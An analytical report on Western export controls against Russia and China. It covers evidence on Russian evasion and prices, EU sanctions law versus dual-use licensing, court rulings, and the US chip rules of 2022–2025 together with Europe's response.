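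Other economists think the controls worked less well. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024), a Bruegel working paper, found that Russian imports of battlefield goods had surged since mid-2022, nearly to their pre-invasion level. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), from the French institute CEPII, reported that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced a third of all sanctioned products and two thirds of the strategic ones.

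Some of this disagreement comes from different measures. Total imports can fall even if other suppliers fully replace two thirds of strategic products, provided the remaining third is valuable enough. Bruegel's comparison is in dollars, and a dollar bought Russia less in 2023 than in 2021. The customs-based estimate of 27 per cent seems the safest single figure for sanctioned goods as a whole. Estimates for priority goods vary more, from almost no fall in Bruegel's data to a fall of more than half in KSE's.

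Russia's success also varied by product. Before the war it bought most of its integrated circuits from the Netherlands, usually about $20 million worth a month. In December 2021 it bought $63 million worth, apparently to stockpile them. Hong Kong later became the main source, but its sales barely made up for the lost Dutch supply, let alone losses from other countries. Bearings and optical parts were easier to replace because Russia found new sellers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Computer-controlled machine tools and their components are the only tier whose imports to Russia have risen since the controls began. Russia used to buy most of them from allied countries and now depends on China.

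Many of the goods Russia got from China were Western brands. The US State Department estimated that intermediaries in China supplied more than $2.3 billion in priority goods made by American and other allied producers between the invasion and January 2024. Smaller routes grew quickly too. Combined exports by four large US chipmakers to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022, according to a Senate inquiry reported by Newsday. Ito looked for such routes by matching each country's imports of a product from the EU with its exports of the same product to Russia. He found that China, India, Turkey and some countries on the Caspian Sea had expanded their sales.

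Restricted goods could reach Russia even if the allies' rules matched almost perfectly, because China had no such rules and the goods were small, common and easy to resell. Weak enforcement made this worse. BIS sends officials abroad to check that a buyer exists and is using the goods as promised. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 they made 676 checks connected mainly with Russia or Belarus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). They rated 544 buyers favourably and 38 unfavourably, and could not complete the other 94 checks.

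The auditors were more worried about how BIS chose whom to check. Its specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and with spreadsheets. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, another went back five years, and most of those interviewed did not say that they used the agency's targeting guidelines. BIS had opened 290 cases involving exports to Russia or Belarus and closed only seven, but a case usually takes four or five years.

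### What Russia paid

Higher prices are a second measure of the controls' effect, because they reduce what Russia can buy with the same money. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a study for the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), compared the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion. It also looked separately at exporters such as China and Turkey. Prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. The average price of sanctioned goods sent from China to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sent to other countries, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

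Ball bearings show why trade values alone can mislead. China's sales of them to Russia rose by 76 per cent in value from 2021 to 2024, Fortune (2025) reported, but the quantity fell by 13 per cent. The change in price follows:

price in 2024 ÷ price in 2021 = 1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02

Russia paid about twice as much per bearing and received fewer of them, while the trade statistics in dollars showed a boom.

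The KSE tracker gives a much higher figure for China. In 2025 Russia paid about 300 per cent more for Chinese priority goods than China's other customers did, or four times the price. The tracker compares buyers in the same year, whereas BOFIT measured the change since 2021, and Russia was already paying extra before the war. Some of the gap may also reflect better or more specialised products under the same customs code. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price stayed below 50 per cent for most of the war and appeared to shrink in recent months. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no causal claim, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how one averages very different goods.

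The Commerce Department estimated that higher costs left a $5 billion gap between the critical items Russia wanted to import in 2023 and those it obtained. The department was judging its own policy, but its estimate agrees in direction with the independent studies. The price evidence supports the claim that the controls strained Russia's war industry, but not that they stopped it. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

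### What Washington and Brussels did after January 2025

The second Trump administration left the Russia controls in place. The licence requirements were still in force on 5 December 2025, according to a legal survey published by Mondaq (2025). That September, BIS made the administration's first Russia-related additions to the Entity List, and it listed some companies solely for trying to send high-priority goods to Russia. Mondaq took this as a sign that Washington still relied on the system it had built with its G7 partners under Biden.

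BIS added 82 entities to the Entity List in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, for reasons connected with several countries, but none in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). From 2018 to 2024 it had made additions every 35 days on average. By 26 June 2026 eight months had passed without one, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). The pause covered every country, so it does not prove a softer line on Russia in particular. But Russian buyers keep changing their suppliers and company names, so the list becomes less useful the longer it goes without updates.

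In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, so a listed trader could no longer carry on through a subsidiary with a new name. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 and scheduled it to return on 9 November 2026.

The US government also lost some of its capacity to investigate. The Justice Department's KleptoCapture task force, which had charged more than 100 people with sanctions and export control violations or related crimes, ended in February 2025. On 21 May the State Department's chief economist stopped analysing Russia's sanctions evasion worldwide because the money for contractors had run out. But enforcement continued. US authorities had taken seven export enforcement actions in 2026 by late June, six of them involving Entity List violations.

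The EU kept adding names and restrictions. Its 18th sanctions package, in July 2025, added 26 entities to the list of those facing tighter export restrictions, according to the Council of the European Union (2025). The Council also reported that the 19th package added another 45 in October. BOFIT (2025) noted that this package also sanctioned banks and firms in places such as China and the Emirates. The 20th package, of 23 April 2026, again covered the military industry and trade, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026).

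On 23 July 2026 EU governments agreed a 21st sanctions package, with new restrictions on oil, gas and finance. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy reported that they also gave European companies another year to transship Russian liquefied gas to other countries, at the request of Greece, which has a large tanker fleet. The EU had already moved ahead of Washington on oil in July 2025, when it and the UK announced a cut in the G7's price cap on Russian crude from $60 to $47.60 a barrel.

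Less is known about the joint bodies. The ministers of the Trade and Technology Council met in April 2024, their last meeting before the change of administration in Washington. In September 2025 GAO mentioned two other groups in which the Commerce Department had worked with partners on enforcement, a G7 sub-working group and the Export Enforcement Five. The Five are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, without the EU. It is unclear whether either group still met in 2026.

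The common list of battlefield goods suggests that cooperation on Russia may have slowed. The Commission had promised to adjust the list periodically as new evidence came from Ukraine, and the partners revised it several times in the first year. But in September 2026 the web page for the European Commission's *List of common high priority items* (2024) still gave 22 February 2024 as the date of the last update. The partners may have thought the list complete, but Russian weapons and supply routes had changed a good deal in those two and a half years. By then Washington's main complaint about its allies was over chipmaking equipment, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* named as a particular concern among the areas where partners' controls did not match its own.

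## Why can the EU act as one on Russia but not on exports to China?

The EU restricted exports to Russia through sanctions, which bind companies in every member state once all 27 governments have agreed to them. The governments have not agreed to similar sanctions to keep chips or chipmaking machines from China. Those exports fall under the EU's ordinary dual-use rules, which combine a common list of controlled items with licensing by each member state. The Commission can add little to that list unless governments have first agreed to the same controls internationally, and for several years Russia could often block such agreements.

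### Two legal routes

EU sanctions begin as foreign policy decisions under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union. A member state or the High Representative, who leads the EU's foreign policy, proposes them, and the Council of member states' ministers decides whether to adopt, renew or lift them. Several groups of diplomats review the text first, including the working party for the region concerned, the foreign relations counsellors and finally the 27 ambassadors, according to the Council of the European Union. The Council then decides by consensus, according to *The adoption of EU sanctions*, a guide from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A single government can therefore still block the measure at this last stage.

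A foreign policy decision binds governments, but a second legal act, a regulation, is needed to oblige companies to stop selling. Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in *Part Five The Union's External Action*, requires the Council to adopt "the necessary measures" once a foreign policy decision provides for cutting economic relations with a country. The High Representative and the Commission jointly propose the regulation, and the Council only has to inform the European Parliament.

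The second act, a regulation, needs only a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. This lower threshold makes little difference, because the Council of the European Union adopts both acts at the same time and the first, a decision, requires unanimity. In February 2025, for example, the Council adopted a decision and a regulation together to tighten its ban on dual-use exports to certain organisations under the Belarus sanctions.

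Dual-use controls are part of trade policy. They rest on Article 207 of the same treaty, which covers the common commercial policy, where the EU has exclusive power. The European Parliament and Council passed the current law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation, under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which member states in the Council can outvote a reluctant government.

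In practice, the EU finds it harder to restrict exports to China than to sanction Russia, although on paper it should be easier. This is because the Dual-Use Regulation leaves most of the important decisions to the member states.

| | Sanctions, as on Russia | Dual-use controls, as on China |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty basis | Article 29, then Article 215 | Article 207 |
| Agreement needed for a new common control | All 27 governments | Commitments that governments have accepted in the international regimes, or a new EU law |
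| Source of the item list | The Council writes it, and can borrow from Annex I | Mostly the regimes |
| Usual effect | A ban with stated exceptions | A licence requirement |
| Who decides on a single sale | A national authority, if an exception might apply | A national authority, on its own judgement |
| Restrictions by one state alone | Not needed for goods under the ban | Possible through a national control list |

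### Can a government call an export restriction "security" and keep it national?

The European Court of Justice answered this question in a case about a furnace for Libya. Fritz Werner, a German company, had installed a repair shop with a foundry there between 1979 and 1982. In 1991 it applied for a licence to export a vacuum-induction furnace to Libya, and the German authorities refused. That September, Germany had added such furnaces to its national control list, with entries aimed specifically at Libya, because it feared they would help the country's missile programme.

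The company sued, and a court in Frankfurt asked the European Court of Justice whether the common commercial policy covered only measures with commercial aims. If so, Germany would have been free to restrict exports for foreign policy reasons.

In *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995), the European Court of Justice held that a measure preventing or restricting exports falls within the common trade policy even if its objectives concern foreign policy and security. Otherwise, each government could narrow that policy by deciding for itself that its security was involved, and differences between national rules would disturb trade inside the Community. National restrictions were therefore lawful only if the Community had specifically authorised them.

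On the same day the Court decided *Leifer*, a criminal case against three men over exports of dual-use goods. According to the European Commission's white paper, the Court held that the nature of such goods could not take them outside the common commercial policy either.

Germany nevertheless got most of what it wanted in *Werner*. The Community had already authorised member states, in a 1969 regulation, to restrict exports for reasons such as public security. The judges read "public security" broadly to include a state's external security, which a serious disturbance to its foreign relations could affect. They left the Frankfurt court to apply this reading to the oven, but EU law did not prohibit a licence requirement.

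The judgments made dual-use exports an EU matter, so the Commission would have to defend a Dutch or Spanish control at the World Trade Organization if another country challenged it. But they also confirmed that a government may act alone on security grounds, and gave it considerable freedom to define those grounds.

In 1994 the governments had split the first EU-wide dual-use system between a trade regulation and a foreign policy decision. The judgments made that split hard to justify, and later dual-use regulations have rested on trade policy alone. The Dual-Use Regulation still expressly preserves member states' right to use the national security exception in the 2015 regulation that now governs exports in general.

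### What the member states kept

An exporter applies to the authority of the member state where it is established for a licence that is valid throughout the EU. National law or practice determines how long officials may take to decide. They must consider their country's foreign and security policy, its international commitments and the risk that someone will divert the goods. Two governments could therefore judge the same machine and the same Chinese buyer differently without breaking EU law. In 2024 member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion, about 3 per cent of the EU's goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

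Other governments have some influence over these decisions, but usually not a veto. If the goods are in another member state, that state has ten working days to object, and its objection is binding. A government that believes a sale would harm its essential security can ask the licensing state to refuse it. The two must consult within ten working days, but the licensing state may then approve the sale if it notifies the other member states. A state must also consult any government that has refused an essentially identical transaction, but may still approve the sale if it explains why. The Commission receives notice of refusals but has no vote on any licence.

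Member states, rather than the EU itself, also hold nearly all the EU's seats in the multilateral export control regimes. The EU belongs to only one of the four main regimes, the Australia Group, and is an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When the Commission wrote its white paper, eight member states were outside the Missile Technology Control Regime and Cyprus was outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Cypriot exporters must follow Wassenaar's electronics controls even though their government has no vote there.

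### How Russia's veto reached the EU's list for China

Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission amend Annex I by a delegated act, a legal instrument for updating parts of a law without passing a new one. But any change has to match commitments that the member states, or the EU where applicable, have accepted in the regimes or under international treaties, so the Commission cannot add a machine merely because its own experts consider it dangerous.

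An ordinary update starts with a decision in one of the regimes. The Commission then drafts the change with national experts and adopts it, and the Parliament and the Council have two months to object. Once in force, the act applies directly in every member state. The process is slow even when nobody objects. The 2026 update was already before the Council's dual-use working party on 27 January, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026). The Commission announced it in September, and *Check your material master*, from the trade software company AEB, gave 20 November as its effective date.

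Russia's veto in Wassenaar also delays EU controls, because the Commission ordinarily adds items to Annex I only after Wassenaar has agreed on them. According to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, Russia has used the veto to block updates since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and France, Germany, Italy and several other member states have adopted national lists for some emerging technologies.

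For the sanctions on Russia, the Council of the European Union wrote Annex VII of its February 2022 regulation itself and could include whatever the 27 governments agreed on, without relying on Wassenaar. Russia could not veto these sanctions, but its vote in Wassenaar could keep a technology off the EU's common list for exports to China.

The governments did not want to replace Wassenaar or leave it. In May 2022 Ireland, which chaired the group's plenary, told its EU partners that participating states generally understood that replacing the regime was "not an option". Wassenaar's experts had cancelled a meeting because of the war, although both Russia and Ukraine were willing to continue.

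In 2025 the Commission found a way around Russia's veto. That May, all the member states told it that they accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and it used these commitments as the basis for adding items (European Commission, 2025). The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the additions as controls that EU governments had endorsed but the regimes could not agree unanimously. The 2026 update also includes commitments of this kind. This method avoids Russia's veto, but each time the Commission appears to have relied on every EU government accepting the commitments first. It is unclear whether fewer would be enough.

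### Controls on items outside Annex I

Four articles of the Dual-Use Regulation allow officials to control an item that is not on the common list, but none gives the Commission a general power to do so.

Article 4, the catch-all, requires an exporter to get a licence for an unlisted item if its national authority informs it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The same applies if the item may be intended for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require an exporter to apply for a licence whenever it has grounds to suspect such a use.

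The military test is fairly narrow. It covers items that will go into listed military goods, equipment for developing, making or maintaining those goods, and unfinished products for a plant that makes them. A Chinese factory that produces only phone processors would fall outside it, even if its success worried governments for strategic reasons. There is also legal doubt about whether the test applies to China, because the regulation refers to arms embargoes that the Council has imposed by a decision or common position, whereas the EU's embargo on China comes from a 1989 declaration by its leaders.

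National laws also differ. Even within Belgium, Flanders and Wallonia regulate dual-use exports under separate decrees (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

Article 5 applies the same method to cyber-surveillance items, meaning products specially designed for covert monitoring of people through their data or communications. It aims to prevent their use in internal repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Member states have 30 working days, with a possible extension, to review a control that another state reports. If all 27 agree that the same kind of transaction needs a licence, the Commission publishes the item and, where appropriate, the destinations. Few other common EU controls can begin outside a regime, but the Commission reported in January 2024 that nobody had yet tested this procedure. Article 5 does not cover chipmaking equipment, which is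 not designed for surveillance.

Article 9 is much more useful for chip tools. It allows a member state to ban an unlisted item or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. The government does not need permission from Brussels, but it must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give its precise reasons. The Commission then publishes the measure. If the government has a national control list, the Commission also adds it to an EU-wide compilation. The Commission published a new compilation in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). The listed controls apply to every destination outside the EU unless an entry specifies otherwise.

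Article 10 lets other member states use a published list but does not require them to. Suppose Spain has listed a quantum computing component and an Austrian company wants to export the same component. The company needs an Austrian licence under Article 10 only if the Austrian authority informs it that the component may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. If Austria lets the export go ahead, Spain may not find out, because Austria has to report refusals under this article but not exports it allows.

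### One lithography machine, two destinations

Suppose a Dutch manufacturer wants to ship an immersion DUV machine from Rotterdam in late 2023. The model is not in Annex I, but it is on the list of chipmaking equipment the Netherlands adopted that June. American rules, which are separate from the EU's system, may also apply.

If the buyer is in Russia, the EU has already made the main decision. The High Representative and the Commission proposed the sanctions regulation, all 27 governments agreed to the policy behind it, and the Council adopted it. The ban on Annex I items does not cover this machine, but Annex VII extends to less advanced chipmaking equipment. The Dutch licensing authority can only consider whether one of the regulation's exceptions applies. It cannot approve the sale on the grounds that the machine is harmless or the customer respectable. If no exception applies, Dutch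 customs officers must stop the shipment, as German officers would have to in Hamburg.

The Dutch government could not lift this ban by itself, but it could threaten to block the sanctions at their next renewal, which also requires unanimity. The EU's unity on Russia therefore depends on all 27 member states agreeing again at each renewal.

If the buyer is in China, the decisions come from different places:

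- In Wassenaar, the member governments have not agreed to list this model, so the Commission has no entry to copy into Annex I.
- In The Hague, the Dutch government decides that exports of the machine raise a public security concern and puts it on the national list under Article 9. The other 26 governments have no vote.
- In Brussels, the Commission receives the notification and publishes the list.
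- The manufacturer applies for a licence, and the Dutch authority decides whether this particular buyer may have the machine. It can say yes.
- Dutch customs officers check that the shipment has a licence.

If a German company wants to sell an identical machine from Hamburg to the same Chinese buyer, the Dutch list does not bind it. Germany can require a licence under its own rules, or inform the company under Article 10 that the machine raises a security concern. If it does neither, the sale can go ahead. The Netherlands can partly prevent a Dutch exporter from sending its own machine through Hamburg. It may require a licence for the transfer to Germany if the exporter knows that the machine will leave the EU without further processing. This does not cover an honest sale to a German factory that resells the machine years later. The Commission has warned of "forum shopping" between member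 states.

EUV machines are in Annex I, the EU's common control list, so all 27 member states must require a licence to export one to China. The list does not oblige any of them to refuse the licence. A Dutch exporter would still apply to the Dutch authority, which would decide alone.

### Member states and Working Group 7

The same division affected the EU's talks with Washington. The Commission ran the EU side of the Trade and Technology Council's export control group, but it needed the member states' officials at almost every step. These officials meet in the Council of the European Union's Working Party on Dual Use Goods, and the partly published minutes of its 23 May 2022 meeting show that they supervised the work closely.

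The officials had agreed the export control annex before the EU and the US issued it at Paris-Saclay, although politicians made some final changes. A week later, the officials turned to the group's work programme, which they had been discussing and amending since December 2021. The Commission had prepared another version to reflect the cooperation on Russia and a proposal for regular exchanges of information. Some governments wanted clearer priorities and were wary of the ambitious deadlines, so the Commission agreed to revise the programme again.

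The officials also went through the draft agenda for the June meeting with the Americans and considered whether the Commission or the member states should take the lead on each item. The Netherlands and Spain were to give presentations, so American negotiators would meet the Commission together with some of the governments that issue the licences.

In one comment, delegates wanted the title of the work programme to reflect the group's focus on export restrictions linked to sanctions, and to make clear that "export controls and sanctions are not the same". The minutes do not record why, and delegates may only have wanted legal accuracy. The distinction also helped governments that wanted to keep control of their licensing, because cooperation on Russia, if treated as sanctions work, did not commit them to similar controls on other countries.

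The minutes also record a weakness of the sanctions route. When the Council puts several measures into one package, a dispute about one of them can delay an export control that nobody opposes. The Commission had proposed more export restrictions for the sixth package of Russia sanctions, including controls on chemicals that could serve as weapons. Member states seemed ready to accept these restrictions, but the package was still held up because governments disagreed about other parts of it.

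A new round of EU sanctions on Russia in July 2026 also affected 14 firms from mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (Xu, 2026). China responded by adding 14 European entities to its export control list. The 27 EU governments had agreed to act against the Chinese firms as part of their policy on Russia. They could use the same treaty articles to ban sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but only if all 27 first agreed to make the ban part of their foreign policy towards China and accepted the risk of retaliation.

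## What chip controls did the US impose on China, and how did the EU respond?

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, to the machines that make them and to Americans who could help its most advanced chip factories. BIS tightened these rules in October 2023 and December 2024. The EU adopted no matching controls. It talked to Washington about chip shortages and subsidies, promised to improve its own export control system, and left restrictions on chipmaking equipment to its member states, above all the Netherlands. In 2025 Washington began to allow sales of some advanced chips to China, which weakened the case for controls it had been making to Europe.

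### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rules on 7 October 2022, and they took effect in stages over the next two weeks. The agency called the matter urgent and did not ask for public comments first. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it described the controls as "unilateral" and promised to replace them if one of the multilateral regimes adopted its own. In contrast, the controls on Russia that February had started with 32 partner countries.

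BIS justified the controls by arguing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. China also deliberately combines civilian and military industry, so an exporter often cannot tell where a chip will end up. BIS therefore based most of its limits on technical performance, regardless of the buyer. The EU's catch-all control depends on an item's military use, so the EU could not easily have used it to stop the same sales to a civilian factory.

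A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which matters because AI developers link thousands of chips together. It also had to reach a score of 4,800 for processing performance:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Because of that score and its 600-gigabyte-per-second links, it needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. Factories outside the United States make many such chips, so BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule to cover them. A second new rule of this kind covered parts for Chinese supercomputers, and BIS defined a supercomputer by its computing power and physical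 size.

For chipmaking, BIS put certain machines on its control list, but it also controlled ordinary goods. Any item under US jurisdiction needed a licence if the exporter knew it would help to make chips at a Chinese factory that produced any of the following:

- processors and other logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors;
- flash memory with 128 or more layers;
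- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below.

Even an American pump that was not on the control list needed a licence if it was going to such a factory. BIS's default was to refuse, but it judged applications case by case for factories in China whose owners were from the United States or certain friendly countries.

The restrictions on US persons also covered work with entirely foreign goods. In late 2022, for example, an American engineer at a Dutch toolmaker would have needed a US licence to service one of its machines in a Chinese factory that made 14-nanometre processors, even if nothing in the machine brought it under US jurisdiction. The engineer would also have needed a licence to ship such a machine there or to help someone else ship it.

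BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, including 1,600 for advanced chips and the computers containing them, and only 50 under the new entry for chipmaking machines. The machine controls mattered more to Europe, which makes few advanced AI chips but dominates part of the market for chipmaking machines.

### How Washington tightened the rules

Nvidia soon designed two chips, the A800 and H800, that fell just outside the limits. It cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The A800 could calculate as fast as the A100 but did not need a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI language model.

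In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about link speed, which brought both chips under control. It also began to measure performance density (processing performance divided by chip area), because otherwise buyers could have replaced one large controlled chip with several small, powerful ones. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a processing performance score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for chips of its density.

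BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to many other countries, to prevent resale to China. A separate rule issued the same day extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment.

The December 2024 rule mattered more to European toolmakers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese companies were still buying machines made outside the United States with American technology, or with chips made using American technology. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two direct product rules for such machines. One covered specified advanced tools going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covered a wider range of tools for Chinese companies that BIS had marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List.

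Under both rules, a single chip could bring a whole machine under US control. The machine counted as a foreign direct product if it contained a chip that had been made, tested or packaged with any major piece of equipment derived from American technology. BIS considered American tools so common in chip factories that exporters should presume every chip met this test. Almost every modern chipmaking machine contains chips, so foreign toolmakers could hardly avoid the rules by removing American parts from their designs.

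The December package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List.

### Who was exempt, and how this differed from Russia

BIS then exempted 33 countries from most of these new controls on foreign-made tools. They included Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and 23 other EU members.

Cyprus and Malta were missing from the list, as were South Korea and Taiwan.

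Suppose a Dutch and a South Korean company make the same advanced etching machine, containing an ordinary control chip. The South Korean company needs a US licence to sell it to a Chinese factory, unless South Korea has equivalent controls. The Dutch company does not need one under the new rule if it exports from the Netherlands. This exemption depends on where the exporter is located, so it does not cover exports by the Dutch company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

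The exemption resembled the one for Russia, but BIS granted it on different terms.

| | Russia, February 2022 | Chipmaking tools, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries exempt | 32, then 33 from March | 33 |
| EU members | All 27 | 25 |
| Stated reason | A commitment to "substantially similar" controls | Membership of multilateral regimes and the legal power to control the tools |
| Route for other countries | Make the same commitment | List the same tools and apply the same licence review policy |

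Under the Russia sanctions, governments earned the exemption by promising to impose their own controls. In December 2024, most European governments received it because they were able to impose controls, whether or not they had done so. The list of exempt countries included the Netherlands and Japan, which had already restricted some of their own chipmaking machines, but also countries such as Portugal and Latvia, which have no comparable toolmakers. The Bureau of Industry and Security offered terms closer to the Russian ones only to countries outside that list. Those terms were strict, requiring countries to control the same items as the United States and apply the same licence review policy.

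The EU as a whole had little reason to adopt a common control, because BIS had exempted 25 national governments individually and none would automatically lose its exemption if the EU did nothing. But the US could still change the list of exempt countries, and the MATCH Act would turn its general expectation into a deadline.

### What the EU and the US said together

The ministers of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council met near Washington on 5 December 2022, two months after the first chip rules. In their statement, they named Russia and Belarus in the passage on export controls, but not China. They mentioned China elsewhere, in a passage about its treatment of foreign medical device companies. The two sides promised to consult on "new regulatory actions" and to cooperate on controls for sensitive and emerging technologies. On chips, they agreed to warn each other about supply disruptions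 and to share information about subsidies.

At the press conference, a New York Times reporter asked whether the ministers had discussed American requests about ASML, and whether such exports would remain a matter for national governments. Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said they had not discussed ASML specifically but had talked "extensively" about semiconductor export controls, according to the US Department of State's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Co-Chairs Joint Press Availability* (2022). She expected the council to help align chip controls as it had with controls on Russia, and said American officials were talking to the Dutch government "daily, weekly".

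Neither of the two Commission vice-presidents on the platform answered the question about national governments. Margrethe Vestager instead talked about preventing chip shortages and being open about subsidies, where the Commission had its own powers and an agreement to present.

The Commission had also sent the draft statement to member states for endorsement, according to the Council of the European Union's *(draft) EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022). The statement was not binding, but if it had committed the EU to restricting chip exports to China, the Commission would still have been asking governments to endorse a policy they had not agreed to.

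At the ministers' May 2023 meeting in Luleå, Sweden, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council reported that the early warning system was complete and that the two sides had begun exchanging information on chip subsidies. They also set up consultations between senior officials to prevent a subsidy race. The export control passage, carried by the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, again concentrated on Russia and did not mention China. In it, the two sides promised to consult before introducing export controls on "sensitive items". Each side remained free to decide for itself, and BIS tightened its chip rules five months later.

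CEPA urged the EU and US to endorse a common approach to technology exports to China at their next meeting. They had still not adopted a joint control by April 2024, when ministers met in Leuven, Belgium, for the last time before that year's elections. They reported progress in harmonising licensing decisions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *TTC Highlights Progress on Export Licensing, US Stresses Enforcement* (2024).

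In the Leuven talks on chips, the concern about China was what it sold. The two sides extended their semiconductor cooperation for three years and focused on "legacy" chips, the older types used in cars, household appliances and medical devices. Raimondo put China's share of these chips at about 60 per cent, according to TechNode's *US and EU forge alliance to target China's legacy chip dominance* (2024). Europe and the US feared that subsidised Chinese factories would flood the market and drive out competitors.

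Van Gerven's *US, EU keep a close eye on China's mature semiconductor capacity* quotes the statement, in which the US and EU agreed to share market intelligence and said they "may develop joint or cooperative measures". This was a possible trade defence against cheap chips from China and would not have stopped advanced chips or machines from entering the country.

### Why Europe held back

American officials presented the chip controls as a security policy that should not be weakened for commercial reasons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in key technologies. Alan Estevez, who oversaw BIS, said the US would "not balance trade with national security". In April 2023 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen tried to reassure critics that the US was not seeking a commercial advantage.

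CEPA, which collected these remarks, found that many European governments wanted to weigh security against trade. German Chancellor Olaf Scholz had softened his government's China strategy and avoided endorsing aggressive controls on advanced technology. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, wanted a "more effective export control system" but a policy towards China that was "not confrontational".

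European distrust of US export controls predated the chip rules. Governments had usually agreed on export controls together, but the Trump administration imposed its Huawei controls unilaterally and then tried to get other countries to adopt them. Weiner, in *TTC in Context*, written when the council first met in 2021, noted that many Europeans regarded the campaign against Huawei as thinly veiled protectionism. At the time, Washington was also restricting European trade on national security grounds. Weiner added that some foreign suppliers had gained Chinese customers when American rivals could no longer sell to them, and so had reason to oppose European controls.

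In June 2023, the Commission and Borrell presented the EU's broader response, the European Economic Security Strategy. They promised to assess several economic risks with member states, including the leakage of sensitive technology, to implement the Dual-Use Regulation fully, and to propose ways of making it more effective. The strategy supported von der Leyen's aim of "de-risking" trade with China, which meant reducing dangerous dependencies without cutting off trade in general. It did not commit the EU to control any particular chip or machine.

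Even this cautious plan worried France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which feared that de-risking would infringe on their right to set national security policy. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* predicted slow progress towards giving the Commission power over chip exports because all 27 governments would have to approve it. That probably overstates the formal obstacle, since the EU can amend the Dual-Use Regulation by qualified majority. But these four governments, which represent about half of the EU's population, could have blocked an amendment alone.

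### The American rule that divided the EU

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. It aimed to stop China from using other countries to obtain chips or computing power. According to the Congressional Research Service, it sorted the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 partners were in the top tier, and the partners could buy advanced chips without a licence.
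- Most other countries were in the middle tier. Data centres there could apply for general approval, which BIS would normally grant, but the rule capped the total computing power that each company could send to each country.
- China, Russia and North Korea were among the countries in the bottom tier, for which BIS would normally refuse licences.

Only ten EU members were in the top tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in the middle tier. Six weeks earlier, BIS had exempted Poland's exporters from the new rules on chipmaking tools, but now it limited how many AI chips Poland could buy. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, in which a company can normally build a data centre in any member state.

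The Commission objected at once. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states. They argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk, and that letting the whole EU buy American chips freely was in the US interest.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. That removed the immediate complaint, but governments in the middle tier had learned that cooperating closely on Russia did not guarantee them equal treatment on chips.

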